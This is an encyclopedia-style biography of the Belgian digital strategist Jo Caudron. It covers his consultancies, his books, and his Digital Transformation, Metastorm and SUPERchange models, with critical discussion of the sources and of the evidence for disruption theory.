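# Jo Caudron: Belgian digital entrepreneur, author and speaker

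## Career: from an early Belgian web agency to Dear Media and the speaking circuit

Jo Caudron is an entrepreneur, author and speaker from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. He entered the internet business in 1994, later ran a consultancy that advised large companies on digital strategy, and now works mainly as a strategist, writer and keynote speaker. He is best known for *Digital Transformation* (2014), a management book he wrote with his business partner Dado Van Peteghem. They use "digital transformation" to mean changing a company's business model and organisation, not just its marketing or IT, in response to digital technology. They warn companies about disruption, in which newcomers with a different technology or business model take an established company's market.

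Most accounts of his career come from speaker agencies, publishers, conference organisers and Caudron himself, all of whom have something to sell. The trade site Consultancy.eu has published news articles about his firms, but they quote only the firms' own partners. The accounts give the same outline of his career but differ on dates, numbers and who founded what.

### The 1994 agency and the start-ups

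The speaker agency A-Speakers gives the most detailed account of Caudron's start. Its *Jo Caudron* says he discovered the internet more or less by accident around 1994 and set up an agency with his brother and two friends. A-Speakers calls it the first digital agency in Belgium but does not name it, which makes the claim hard to check against other early Belgian web firms. *Jo Caudron* from The Next Speaker, another speaker agency, also calls him the founder of Belgium's first digital agency but does not mention his brother or friends. Both speaker agencies take bookings for him, so their agreement adds little support for the claim.

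Caudron then co-founded "over a dozen" internet companies, including web agencies, creative agencies, interactive television companies and online publishers, according to his author biography on the bookselling site BookBaby, which dates from his years at the consultancy Dear Media. A-Speakers says that he was involved in a dozen start-ups over fifteen years, and that he is still very proud of some while others were "endeavours to forget quickly".

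Other biographies give a much higher number. Digimedia's *Jo Caudron*, a speaker's note on a Belgian site, says he founded or co-founded more than two dozen digital companies. The Next Speaker also writes "more than two dozen", while his current publisher, in LannooCampus' *Jo Caudron*, writes "more than 20". He is unlikely to have started another dozen companies between the BookBaby and Digimedia texts, since both say he had spent about twenty years in the online business. More probably, whoever wrote the later texts counted more generously. None of the texts names the companies, so the evidence supports little more than "at least a dozen, with partners".

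### Dear Media

According to his BookBaby biography, Caudron founded the consultancy Dear Media (also written DearMedia) in 2006 to help organisations with digital strategy. The firm then had six consultants, and its clients were large European organisations in retail, banking, media, government, human resources and heavy industry. Caudron was managing partner and handled the high-level strategy work.

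The trade press gives later dates and a second founder. According to Consultancy.eu's *Duval Union Consulting rebrands as Scopernia* (2020), Caudron and Van Peteghem teamed up in 2009 to launch their own consultancy under the brand DearMedia. An article with the same title, published a week earlier on the Middle Eastern trade site Consultancy-me.com, puts the founding in 2011. The 2006 and 2009 dates are compatible if Caudron started the firm alone and Van Peteghem became his partner about three years later. That would make Caudron the founder of Dear Media and both men co-founders of the later partnership, but this is an inference and doesn't explain the 2011 date.

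The partners turned what they had learned from clients into their book. In the introduction to the first edition of *Digital transformation*, Caudron and Van Peteghem (2014) describe advising chief executives in news media, broadcasting, banking, human resources, the car industry and retail. They also admit they argued over whether to publish, since the method was their core business and a book would give it away, but they decided that sharing knowledge openly was the more modern way to work. Doing so also turned out to be good for business, as the firm's later expansion into the Gulf shows.

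### Duval Union Consulting

Dear Media became Duval Union Consulting in 2015, but two Consultancy.eu articles differ on how. According to the 2020 article, partners Caudron and Van Peteghem renamed their company when they joined forces with Duval Union, a group of marketing agencies. *Digital specialist Duval Union Consulting enters Dutch consultancy market* (2018) instead states that Duval Union Consulting acquired DearMedia in 2015. It also states that Caudron and Van Peteghem founded Duval Union Consulting in 2009, which would mean that one of their companies bought the other. The simpler reading is that the group took a stake in Dear Media and the consultancy took the group's name. This fits the ownership figures from 2020, when Duval Union still held 30 percent after a restructuring that left the partners with a majority.

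By January 2018 the firm had grown from Dear Media's six consultants to about twenty. Consultancy.eu listed the bank Belfius and the financial federation Febelfin among the firm's Belgian clients, along with Renault, Volvo, the media groups de Persgroep and Sanoma, and the drinks brands Spa and Douwe Egberts. The firm had also worked for Danfoss in Denmark and for Orange and Thalys in France.

The most important client was the Chalhoub Group, a luxury retailer in the Middle East. The Chalhoub brothers found the two Belgians through their book and hired the firm to help design a digital strategy. After nearly a year of work, the two sides formed a joint venture, Duval Union Consulting Middle East, which opened in Dubai at the start of 2018 to serve the region from Lebanon and Egypt to Saudi Arabia.

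The firm opened an Amsterdam office the same month under Jeroen de Groot, a Dutch consultant with 25 years in business transformation. De Groot hoped to make the firm "a major force in the sector" in the Netherlands. The office seems not to have lasted. Two years later, Consultancy.eu reported that the firm still had around twenty consultants, based only in Ghent and Dubai.

Sources differ on what one figure from this period counts. Consultancy.eu wrote in 2018 that more than a hundred companies worldwide were using the firm's approach, and in the same article De Groot spoke of a record of over 100 projects. *Becoming future-proof*, Digimedia's announcement for one of Caudron's talks, said that Caudron himself had helped "over 100 large organizations". A hundred projects could come from far fewer than a hundred clients, and a company can use a published method without hiring its inventors.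 The project count is the most modest of the three claims and the most plausible for a firm of that size.

### Scopernia and his position in 2026

In February 2020 the consultancy changed its name again, to Scopernia. The name combines "scope", Copernicus and "nia", which Consultancy.eu translates as Swahili for purpose and Arabic for goal-oriented. Nils van Dam, a former head of Unilever in Belgium who was by then chief executive, said companies could no longer plan around digital disruption alone and also had to understand social changes in work, housing, mobility and health. Caudron had also turned to social change in his own writing, with a book on the transformation of society published in Dutch in 2019.

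Caudron, Van Peteghem and Van Dam each held 20 percent of the renamed firm, Duval Union 30 percent and Chalhoub the remaining 10. Consultancy-me.com reported that an ownership restructuring had given the three partners their joint majority. Consultancy.eu quoted Van Dam as saying the old name had "fitted perfectly", a remark Consultancy-me.com attributed to Caudron. The two trade sites evidently worked from the same company announcement, so their matching shareholding figures should count as one source. A press release on Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, also named BNP Paribas, HSBC, PepsiCo and Engie as current or past clients of the Dubai office.

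It is less clear whether Caudron is still at Scopernia. In 2021 the insurance association AMICE introduced him to its congress as an adviser working from "his strategy boutique Scopernia". The latest dated link between them is his A-Speakers profile, which advertises a keynote for 2022 and also calls Scopernia his company. The biographies that accompany his newest book, from LannooCampus and The Next Speaker, call him a transformation strategist and name no firm. A-Speakers' *Dado Van Peteghem* still presents Van Peteghem as founding partner of Scopernia, alongside two other ventures, Social Seeder, a platform that turns employees into brand ambassadors, and Speakersbase, which connects speakers with audiences.

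Caudron's recent biographies don't mention the company, which would fit a departure after 2022. But neither LannooCampus nor The Next Speaker mentions him leaving, and a short biography for readers or event bookers can easily omit an employer. A-Speakers still calls him a partner in Dear Media at the top of its profile, above a text that names Scopernia. That title is clearly out of date, since Duval Union Consulting replaced the Dear Media brand in 2015.

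### Books

The biographies and publishers' records together yield eight titles:

- A book on dealing with social media, which A-Speakers mentions without a title or date.
- A book on how digital technology is changing the media, from 2011. Caudron and Van Peteghem refer to it in *Digital Transformation* as a subject "we" have already covered, so Van Peteghem may have had a hand in it.
- A book on the future of television in Flanders, from 2014, with co-authors Neels, Wauters and Wellens. The evidence is a newspaper column, De Morgen's *Together for our own* (2014), which circulates in a rough machine translation. The columnist liked the book's figures and its call for Flemish broadcasters to work together.
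- *Digital Transformation*, with Van Peteghem, from LannooCampus in October 2014. A second printing followed in October 2015 and a revised third in April 2016, the latter with the Dutch house Van Duuren Management as co-publisher.
- *De wereld is rond*, from Pelckmans Pro in 2019. The English edition, *The World Is Round* (2020), carries Caudron's name alone, and the e-book came out in March of that year. The bookseller Wristers, in its listing for *The World is Round*, credits the Dutch original with the title of Managementboek van het Jaar (Management Book of the Year) for 2020.
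- *The Formula of Accessibility*, on climate change, digital transformation and problems of accessibility.
- *The Formula of the Future*, a guide for companies. And Leuven's *Jo Caudron*, a conference biography, names both *Formula* books and calls this one his latest, which puts it before the next title.
- LannooCampus' *Fuck the system, en andere slechte ideeën voor de toekomst* (2025), on Europe's place in a new world order, published on 24 November 2025. The English edition, LannooCampus' *Fuck the system, and other bad ideas for the future* (2026), followed on 27 April 2026.

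The Next Speaker credits him with seven books, but this list has eight. The first five match the five that A-Speakers counted when *The World Is Round* was his latest, and three more followed. A-Speakers wrote that he "(co-)wrote" its five, whereas The Next Speaker calls him the author of all seven, so the missing book may be one he co-wrote. The most likely one is the television book, which has four authors. Translations don't explain the difference, because counting the English editions separately would raise the total.

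Consultancy.eu dates the first edition of *Digital Transformation* to 2013, but the publisher's imprint in the third edition gives October 2014. In the third edition, Caudron and Van Peteghem (2016) thank readers in almost forty countries. By January 2018, Consultancy.eu was reporting sales in more than 55. Van Peteghem's profile on A-Speakers puts worldwide sales above 50,000 copies but cites no publisher's figure. That would be a large number for a management book that began in Dutch.

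The book was also more of a joint effort than its cover suggests. Caudron and Van Peteghem crowdfunded part of it through advance orders. They insist they would have written it anyway and wanted to see whether others believed in the idea. In the acknowledgements, they credit Sam Wouters, a former intern whose research went into the text almost unchanged, as co-author and editor. They also thank Leo Neels, probably the same Neels who worked on the television book, for supporting one of the book's legal ideas.

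### Speaking

Caudron's talks and books have supported each other from the start. Before *Digital Transformation* came out, Fredo De Smet invited Caudron and his co-author to discuss it at his Gent_M event, and then ordered the first copy. BookBaby's biography from the Dear Media years also lists guest lectures at several schools and universities. His subjects were then still close to his earlier work. A-Speakers offers talks on media innovation, connected radio and television, social media, and mobile phones and tablets.

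During the Duval Union years he spoke mostly about how companies survive. Digimedia announced one 25-minute talk with a statistic about the shrinking lifespan of companies in the S&P 500, the index of large American firms, and asked how a business could make sure of its next decade. Digimedia did not date the announcement but described *Digital Transformation* as selling in more than 45 countries, which places the talk between April 2016, when the count was almost forty, and January 2018, when it was 55. His "Becoming future-proof" talk, from the same period, drew on his work for large financial institutions.

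The pandemic changed what Caudron spoke about and how he delivered his talks. Digimedia's *The World is Round* announces a talk he gave as founding partner of Scopernia on an optimistic future "beyond Corona", and presents him as one of the first speakers to turn his keynotes into digital events. He gave his keynote for the 2021 congress of AMICE, which represents mutual and cooperative insurers in Europe, by video stream under the title *The Art of Transformation*. A year later he was offering a talk called "Impact Transformation", in which he declared digital transformation, theph­rase that gave his best-known book its title, dead and asked companies to aim for a social return as well as a financial one.

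He has since spoken at the Future Generations Conference in Leuven, and The Next Speaker shows him giving a keynote at a TOP seminar of Unizo, the Flemish organisation for the self-employed and small businesses. The agency credits him with hundreds of keynotes over more than thirty years. Far fewer events can be named, and most of those are Belgian, although A-Speakers says he has spoken in nearly every European country. The Next Speaker currently offers three keynotes, on Europe's future, AI and the future of work, as well as workshops for boards and executive teams.

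## The method for companies in Digital Transformation

Caudron and Van Peteghem say they began advising companies on digital disruption in early 2013, less than two years before the first edition of *Digital Transformation* came out. The book opens with the case for change. It then sets out a five-step method called Digital Transformation Modeling (DTM), proposes a way to reorganise the company, and closes with seven metaphors for what digital technology does to a market.

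### Why every company should expect disruption

The argument starts from the financial crisis that began in 2007. In 2014, many managers were waiting for the recovery to bring their customers back. Caudron and Van Peteghem expected consumers to start spending again, but thought many traditional companies would not regain their old position because the rules of their markets had changed in the meantime. A temporary economic crisis would become a lasting structural one. They therefore advise managers of struggling companies to consider whether their sector is being disrupted before blaming the economy.

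The two consultants draw their evidence from case histories of travel, video rental, Kodak, recorded music and classified advertising. They often return to the media, whose path they think many other sectors will follow. In classified advertising, the disrupters were themselves disrupted. The consultants conclude that change has become permanent, so a company that has been through one transformation cannot assume it is finished, and a long-term investment is dangerous if it locks the company into one course.

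Caudron and Van Peteghem are still optimistic, provided the whole company changes. In the first edition, they were firmly convinced that most sectors had enough time to change. In the 2018 revision, they changed only "most" to "many" in that sentence. They also complain in the 2018 edition that IT suppliers had begun in 2015 to use the term "digital transformation" to sell cloud services. They argue that cloud services and a social media presence won't protect a company from challengers with new business models and products.

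If disruption is fairly likely and an early response costs much less than a late one, a company can sensibly prepare for a threat that may never come. This argument doesn't require every sector to collapse as video rental did. Its strength depends on how likely disruption is and how much preparation costs, but the book's case histories don't measure either one.

### The five steps of DTM

Caudron and Van Peteghem lay out the method in this order:

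1. Gathering insights. Managers look at what is changing in technology and in their market. The book tells them beforehand to stop ridiculing new things and to spend time among people who work with technology.
2. Impact analysis. The company asks whether it is ready for the future and fills in a scorecard of the Drivers of Transformation, more than forty factors that determine its exposure to digital change.
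3. Scenarios. Managers identify the forces that will shape their market and work out several possible futures from them.
4. Business cases. They draw up a longlist of possible projects, cut it to a shortlist and write a business case for what remains. They also look at what other companies have done.
5. Trendwatching. The company keeps following developments after the plan is ready.

The impact analysis is the core of the method. It takes up seventeen pages of the 2016 edition, compared with three for gathering insights and four for trendwatching. Openness, transparency and collaboration are among the drivers. *Digital Transformation* treats change as permanent and therefore describes the whole process as an endless loop, in which what a company learns from trendwatching feeds into a new round of insights.

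The marketing overstates what the method can do. A library summary of Caudron and Van Peteghem's book says the model "explains and predicts" the impact of digital technology on an organisation, but the chapter on scenarios rightly starts from the premise that nobody can predict the future. A scorecard only organises a management team's opinions and shows where its members disagree.

### The seven metaphors

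The metaphors give managers terms for the changes they are scoring. They fill about eighty pages, the largest part of the 2016 edition, and each chapter ends with questions for readers about their own company.

- The Glass House stands for transparency. Outsiders can see into a company and comment on it, so it has to respond to them and behave authentically and responsibly.
- The Package is the bundle in which a company sells its products, such as a newspaper. Digital technology lets customers take only the parts they want, and they come to expect more speed, a better price and a better user experience.
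- The Frog jumps over a link in the chain between maker and customer. Old partnerships break up as a result. A brand that publishes its own media, for example, has less need of a newspaper to carry its advertisements.
- The Gatekeeper decides what reaches the public. Crowds, people's own circles of friends, algorithms and new kinds of expert are taking over this role from the established selectors.
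- The Traveller is the customer or employee with a mobile phone, who wants something useful at once, wherever he or she happens to be.
- The Participant helps to make or share things, through online communities, the sharing economy and crowdfunding.
- The Cyborg represents the merging of people and technology through data, connected objects, self-tracking and robots.

The metaphors overlap. For example, an algorithm that picks news stories is a Gatekeeper, but it uses the personal data that the book discusses under the Cyborg. A company that scored both without noticing the connection would count the same threat twice.

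### An illustration: a regional newspaper

Suppose a regional newspaper goes through the five steps. The newspaper, the scoring scale and all the numbers below are invented, and a real scorecard would have ten times as many rows.

In the first step, staff interview readers who have cancelled their subscriptions and shopkeepers who have stopped advertising. They also try the websites and apps these people now use. In the second, the managers score each driver from 1 to 5, once for the newspaper's exposure and once for its readiness. The gap is exposure minus readiness.

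| Driver | Metaphor | Exposure | Readiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops reach customers without the newspaper | Frog | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers want single stories, not the whole paper | Package | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Algorithms choose which news people see | Gatekeeper | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Residents share local news among themselves | Participant | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the third step, the managers choose two uncertainties: whether readers will pay for local news online, and whether local shops will keep advertising next to it. The possible answers combine into four futures. If both happen, the present business moves online more or less intact. If only the readers pay, the newspaper depends on subscriptions, and if only the shops pay, it becomes a free site. If neither pays, the newsroom needs another source of income.

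The fourth step begins with a longlist of ten projects, which the managers cut to three. A digital subscription would work in the two futures where readers pay, and an advertising tool for small shops in the two where shops pay. Local events go on the list for the future in which neither group pays. In the business case for the subscription, each subscriber pays 8 euros a month, or 96 euros a year, so a service that costs 600,000 euros a year needs 6,250 subscribers to break even.

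In the fifth step, a trendwatcher notices that an app for neighbours is spreading quickly in the region. The managers raise their exposure score for residents' sharing from 3 to 5, which widens that gap from 1 to 3. The next round of the loop starts from the updated scorecard.

The method has given the managers a shared list of threats and a reason for each project, which is useful. But a change in one rating could alter the ranking. If the advertising director had rated the newspaper's readiness in the first row at 3 instead of 1, the gap would have shrunk from 4 to 2 and the unbundling of the newspaper would have become the most urgent problem. The managers could not have determined from the scorecard which rating was correct.

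### The organisation to carry it out

Caudron and Van Peteghem tell readers that they need a new company, and spend much of the book explaining how to build one. They first consider whether the chief executive, the head of marketing or the head of IT should lead the change, and argue for a separate Chief Digital Officer instead. This person works with a Digital Leadership Team of Digital Officers, Digital Leads and Digital Supporters, with a wider network around them. The company can find these people among its own staff, recruit them, or buy a small firm for its employees.

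The work takes place in three settings. As the names suggest, the Factory runs the existing business, the Guesthouse houses new activities and outsiders close to that business, and the Garage is for experiments that daily operations would stifle. In the example above, the printed newspaper would belong in the Factory. The subscription might start in the Guesthouse, because it needs the same journalists, and the advertising tool in the Garage, because it could take customers away from the newspaper's sales staff.

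Further chapters deal with budgets, with internal rules and legislation, and with a culture of disruption inside the company.

### The evidence behind the model

Caudron and Van Peteghem tested demand for their book by selling copies in advance, but they say in the first edition that nobody has scientifically tested or researched the model. They based it on their client projects, and they report that clients generally found the simple, no-nonsense approach exactly what they needed to get started. The same statement appears in the 2016 and 2018 editions.

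The 2016 revision drew on the many workshops the two had given by then. They added three chapters, on digital companies that wreck a market without making a profit themselves, on managing different generations of staff, and on building a "transformation fleet". In 2018 they moved the digital agenda, which runs from long-term vision to operational plan, into the fourth step of the method. Such changes can make a method clearer and easier to use, but testing whether it improves results would require comparing companies that used DTM with similar companies that did not, several years later. Client satisfaction is weak evidence of better results, because a good workshop can please managers whatever happens to their company afterwards.

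### How long large companies last

When Digimedia announced Caudron's talk, it said the average lifespan of an S&P 500 company had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20 years. It gave no source.

The figure measures how long companies stay in the index, not how long they survive. A company leaves the S&P 500 when it goes bankrupt, but also when a competitor buys it at a good price or when other companies outgrow it. Because the index always has 500 members, an average stay of 20 years means that about 25 companies leave each year, and an average of 60 years means about eight. The number of departures doesn't show how many were failures or how many had a digital cause.

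The starting figure of 60 years is also doubtful, because Standard & Poor's launched the index in its 500-company form in 1957, so no company could have been in it for 60 years by the end of that decade. Someone must have projected the figure from a low rate of departures or counted years in older, smaller indexes. The American consultancy Innosight popularised nearly the same pair of numbers in 2012, with 61 years for 1958 and 18 years at the time of writing. A later Innosight study put the average at 33 years in 1964 and 24 in 2016. On those figures, the average stay fell by about a quarter rather than two-thirds, and was still above 20 years around the time of Caudron's talk.

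### Disruption theory against its own cases

The book's case histories have a similar weakness. Kodak and the video shops are famous because they lost. A reader who sees only such cases can't tell how often established companies faced the same kind of threat and survived. A computer can also copy and deliver music, news, films and classified advertisements at almost no cost, which isn't true of most products. Banks need licences and carmakers need factories, so what happened to the media may be a poor guide to what will happen to them.

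In "How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?" (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh examined the best-known theory of disruption, developed by Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School. They took 77 cases that Christensen had used as examples and asked experts on each industry whether four elements of the theory were present: the established companies were steadily improving their products, those improvements had gone beyond what customers needed, the companies could have responded but failed to, and they foundered because of the disruption. Only seven cases, or 9 percent, had all four.

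Caudron and Van Peteghem define disruption more loosely than Christensen does. Their definition requires only that a newcomer take the market with a different technology or business model, so a case can meet it while failing Christensen's conditions. The study therefore doesn't refute them, but it weakens arguments from well-known examples, because even cases chosen to illustrate a theory often had other explanations. It also gives managers who are told not to blame the economy a reason not to blame disruption automatically either.

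*Digital business transformation*, from the Swiss business school IMD, goes further and argues that some companies don't need to transform. For them, transformation is expensive, hard to manage and needlessly disruptive, and they would do better to improve their existing business and run it more cheaply. This is the most serious objection to the claim that every sector must prepare. DTM could in principle accommodate it, since a scorecard showing only small gaps would be a reason not to transform the company. But a consultancy that sells transformation has little incentive to reach that result, and *Digital Transformation* steers readers away from it by insisting that companies must act now.

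### Do transformations fail because of people?

Vanderheyden, Viaene and Decroix (2025), researchers at the Belgian business school Vlerick, argue in *The human factor* that digital transformations often fail because companies concentrate on technology and processes and neglect the people who have to use them. Employees keep to their old ways of working, which feel safer, and this cancels out the benefits. The researchers propose four leadership roles: the Vigilant leader stays alert, the Voyager learns, the Visionary inspires and the Vested leader connects people. Anyone, whatever their rank, can take on a role that suits them.

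Vanderheyden, Decroix and Viaene agree with Caudron on the nature of change. *Voorpublicatie*, an extract from their book *Digital at Heart*, describes digital transformation as a continuous series of waves instead of separate projects. According to the figures they cite, about half of the companies that undertake transformations fail, and nearly 74 percent did not improve their business performance. IMD's *How to create a culture of belonging in the workplace* gives a higher estimate from 2021, "up to 90%", and, based on interviews with 200 digital leaders, attributes failure more to people, processes and culture than to technology.

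These numbers measure different things, since a project can finish as planned without raising profits. They also aren't fully independent, because Didier Bonnet of IMD is one of the two researchers credited in the Vlerick discussion of failure and also worked on the IMD interviews. The general finding is more secure than any of the percentages. Van Veldhoven and Vanthienen (2023), in *Best practices for digital transformation based on a systematic literature review*, also call such projects complex and often unsuccessful.

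Caudron and Van Peteghem could reply that they never treated transformation as a matter of technology alone. In each of the three editions from 2014 to 2018, the part on changing the company is about as long as the part on DTM. They call for a different kind of authority and for the power of a network, which is close to the Vlerick view that leadership doesn't depend on rank. In 2016 they added the chapter on generations, which distinguishes staff who grew up with digital technology from those who adopted it later.

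The reply is only partly convincing. In the 2016 edition, the chapter on the digital chief has eleven pages and the one on internal culture has three, the same as in the 2014 and 2018 editions. The book is far more useful to a board deciding whom to appoint than to a department head whose staff fear losing their jobs. Vanderheyden and colleagues at Vlerick give that department head more help, with case studies and exercises on feedback, vulnerability and teamwork. But they too have a model to promote. They say that Viaene and his team developed it and that it has been validated in practice over the years, but they don't report how companies that used it compared with others.

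## From companies to society and Europe

About two years before *De wereld is rond* came out in 2019, Caudron began to wonder whether a good response to digital challengers such as Amazon and Netflix would be enough for established companies. He had spent a decade helping such companies respond, but he writes in the English edition, *The World Is Round*, that society itself seemed to be changing around them.

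Caudron describes three stages. In the first, which he calls digitisation, companies put their existing processes online, mainly to save money. A bank moved its payments and then its loans to the web but remained the same bank. The second is disruption, as when Spotify began selling access to music instead of records. In the third, social stage, he expects changes in how people work, live and travel to affect company strategy at least as much as Amazon does.

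While preparing the book, Caudron spoke to hundreds of people from dozens of organisations. Most said they were still digitising, a handful believed they had a plan for changing their business model, and nobody was entirely confident of having a plan for the social changes. He concedes that this was not a scientific sample. The last answer also proves little, because he had invented the concept he was asking about. The other two answers may reflect poor execution rather than the lack of a broader view, since he was convinced that more and more companies had a sound digital plan but hardly any were carrying it out.

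### The Metastorm

A perfect storm is a rare combination of weather conditions that together do far more damage than expected. In business, the term describes several pressures that converge and destroy an industry, as happened to video rental. Caudron's Metastorm consists of several perfect storms that build at the same time and intensify one another. He admits that he chose the name partly for the dramatic reaction it gets from audiences.

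Caudron picks three storms: work, housing and mobility. He argues that they form the fabric of society, that many other sectors depend on them, and that they are relatively easy to change. He surrounds these three with climate, migration, globalisation, food production, healthcare, education and longer lives.

It makes sense to start with the problems that are easiest to change, but they are not necessarily the most dangerous. Caudron counts climate change, ageing and migration among society's most problematic challenges, yet leaves them outside his central three. The Metastorm is therefore more useful for deciding what to tackle first than for ranking threats. He partly accepts this, since he calls the model a simplification and expects each organisation to weigh the forces differently.

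In an interview on 10 March 2020, just before Belgium's first lockdown, he explained how the three interact. Van Hemelrijck and Coeckelbergs (2020) published the interview as *About the metastorm that is currently raging over banking and society* on The Banking Scene, a conference organiser's site. Since the Second World War, he said, people in the West have practised "linear living". They live in one place, work in another, send their children to school in a third and shop in a fourth. Each place offered the best of its kind, and the car connected them.

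That arrangement is now under strain. AI and flexible contracts make work less certain, climate policy raises doubts about building houses everywhere, and drivers sit in traffic jams or find that their diesel cars are no longer allowed in the city. Caudron said that each of these problems is a headache on its own, but that together they suggest a solution: people who can work near home don't need to buy a car for commuting, so the city doesn't have to ban it. He pointed to Paris, which had just announced that residents should be able to reach everything they need within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle.

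He thinks organisations miss such connections because they are divided into silos. He says that in his first years of building websites, IT, marketing, human resources or sales would order a site without consulting the others, and the results were always bad. Town councils have the same structure, with separate aldermen for mobility, urban development and the economy. An alderman for mobility can try to shorten a traffic jam, but a colleague may have caused it by approving houses far from any jobs.

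The point about silos is convincing. The solution is harder than Caudron makes it sound, because a household often has two earners with specialised jobs in different towns, and people change jobs more often than they move house. A neighbourhood that combines homes, offices and shops may also become expensive. Lower-paid workers would then move further out and need their cars more. The three storms do affect one another, but an improvement in one can make another worse.

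### The picture of 2030

*The World Is Round* has a warning in capitals near the front that the present differs too much from the past for statements about the future. Caudron nevertheless devotes a long chapter to 2030. He assumes in it that society uses the Metastorm as a force for good, and calls the result optimistic and speculative. In the introduction, he describes the whole book as a personal vision and "not scientific". It starts from verifiable figures, but his conclusions are speculation.

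Caudron's vision centres on urban villages, where people live, work and receive healthcare close together. He calls this circular living, the opposite of linear living. Manufacturing and farming return, and care counts as work. Instead of owning a car, people buy trips from an operator that combines public transport, shared cars and bicycles, a model known as mobility as a service. He expects the urban villages to restore a sense of community and to improve health, nature and the climate.

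In the interview with Van Hemelrijck and Coeckelbergs, he described 2030 as close enough to believe in and far enough away to leave some time. He added that some of what he foresaw might happen in 2023 and some in 2040. This is a sensible way to treat a scenario, but it makes the date almost meaningless as a forecast, and the direction of change is easier to check.

So far, the prediction about cars looks wrong. According to the Belgian statistics office Statbel, Belgium had about 5.9 million passenger cars in 2019 and more than 6 million in 2024. The population grew at a similar rate, so cars per head barely changed. MaaS Global, the Finnish company behind Whim, the best-known app for mobility as a service, went bankrupt in 2024. Driverless taxis, which already operate in several American cities, could still revive the idea, but a large shift away from private cars in Belgium by 2030 looks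 unlikely.

Work has moved further in the direction he described. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 5 percent of employed people in the EU usually worked from home in 2019. The share rose to about 13 percent in 2021 and fell to about 9 percent in 2023. Caudron told interviewers that the pandemic would speed up the changes he had described, and he was right about home working. But home working doesn't necessarily lead to urban villages. It can also continue linear living with fewer trips, because someone who goes to the office only once a week can put up with a longer journey and may move further away.

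Caudron expected 3D printing and robots to let Europeans make many goods locally at a fair cost within a decade. Automation reduces the advantage of low wages, but it doesn't favour Europe in particular, because factories in Asia can buy the same machines. The International Federation of Robotics reported that China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in both 2023 and 2024.

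### The SUPERchange model

Caudron's planning method for the Metastorm is called SUPERchange. In *The World Is Round*, Caudron takes the reader from seeing the changes and understanding their impact to predicting the future of the world, planning one's own place in it and acting. By 2025 he had settled on five steps whose initials spell SUPER, and prediction no longer had a step of its own. LannooCampus published this version in *Fuck the System*:

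- See: collect the visible developments and give each one a place. Caudron once used the seven metaphors of *Digital Transformation* for this and later a "Wheel of Disruption", which sorts about fifty forces into five domains. He says other schemes would do as well.
- Understand: ask what each development means and look for patterns. He considers this probably the most important step.
- Plan: use those insights to form a vision and a strategy.
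- Enable: prepare the organisation or society to carry out the plan.
- Run: do it, despite the inertia of existing systems.

The first three steps closely resemble DTM, the method for companies, but also cover society. Caudron calls the model elementary and says its value comes from using it regularly, which he thinks happens too rarely.

Caudron illustrated this reasoning with banks in the interview with Van Hemelrijck and Coeckelbergs. A bank that watches only other banks, he said, is looking from the ground floor. From the third floor it can also see Amazon lending to merchants, less to earn interest than to learn about their business. From the fifth floor it sees changes in society, such as fleets replacing privately owned cars.

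For a retail bank, that last change threatens both car loans and car insurance. A few large contracts with fleet operators would replace many small ones with drivers. The large contracts are riskier because an insurer with a million individual customers can withstand losing some, but losing one fleet contract means losing everyone it covers. The same change also creates a new market. Caudron argued that a company such as Tesla or Uber could not pay for a huge fleet by itself and would need a financial partner. A builder who rented out 500 apartments instead of selling them would also need finance for fifty years. A bank could lend to such platforms, invest in them or set up its own.

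This thinking is useful even if private cars remain common, because the bank can prepare for fleets without relying on them entirely. Applying the model to a whole society is harder, because a society has no equivalent of a bank's board that can adopt a plan. Caudron says the 2030 plan requires, among other things, a shared vision, less polarisation, political will and a new economic model, each of which would be a major achievement. In the interview, he put much of his hope in local governments, which have considerable power over housing and mobility.

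### Impact Transformation and the two *Formula* books

In his 2022 keynote on "Impact Transformation", his call for a social return alongside the financial one, Caudron also proposed a "New Equilibrium". A-Speakers describes this as a healthier and more prosperous state that society would reach after the decade's shocks, which by then included pandemics, climate disasters and war in Europe.

Caudron was exaggerating for the stage when he declared digital transformation dead, since by his own account most companies had barely begun theirs three years earlier. The New Equilibrium also fits poorly with *Digital Transformation*, in which he and Van Peteghem called change permanent. A-Speakers doesn't explain what a company should do when social and financial returns conflict, which is when managers most need advice.

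*The Formula of Accessibility* offers a model for sustainable innovation, according to the Leuven conference biography. Caudron is concerned with housing and mobility, so "accessibility" probably means how easily people can reach work, shops and services. He doesn't mention the book when he looks back on his work in 2025, so it may matter less to him than the others.

He does mention *De Toekomstformule* (2023), the Dutch original of *The Formula of the Future*. The book starts from pressures in five areas (sustainability, living together, geopolitics, finance and AI) and seeks a formula for restarting the economy with respect for people and the planet. Work, housing and mobility were the core of the Metastorm in 2019, and by 2023 geopolitics and AI had joined the main concerns.

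### *Fuck the System* and the case for Europe

In 2020 Caudron told Van Hemelrijck and Coeckelbergs that he had left Europe's dependence on China out of *The World Is Round* because he didn't want anyone to use the book for political purposes. Five years later he wrote a book about geopolitics. He calls the book difficult and even dangerous for him, and expects some readers to find him too progressive on Donald Trump and others to find his solutions too conservative.

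The introduction to the Dutch edition from LannooCampus also contains his frankest account of his own outlook. Although he promotes optimism on stage, he describes himself as more of a pessimist by nature, with cynicism as a defence. Colleagues once gave him a T-shirt with the text "I'm not cynical, everything just sucks". Writing is almost therapy for him, a way of turning worry into a plan. This became harder with each book, and at the end of 2024 he thought it might no longer be possible. Europe's reaction to the upheavals of 2025 restored his hope.

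In the first of the book's three parts, Caudron argues that the world order that shaped modern Europe is breaking up. Russia has returned as an enemy, China has become a great power, and the United States under Trump is dismantling the order it built. He pays most attention to the American forces behind this, including the MAGA movement, the religious right and the owners of large technology companies, because he expects their influence to outlast Trump.

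The second part explains the title, a slogan he rejects. Among his friends and business contacts, both progressives and conservatives have lost faith in politics, the courts, schools, healthcare and the EU. They disagree about what is wrong but reach the same conclusion. He writes that people no longer want to improve the system but to replace it, and that nobody has a plan for a new one. He calls this demolition populism. He first noticed it at the protests against coronavirus measures, where anti-globalists marched beside far-right skinheads, unemployed artists and worried citizens, united only by what they opposed.

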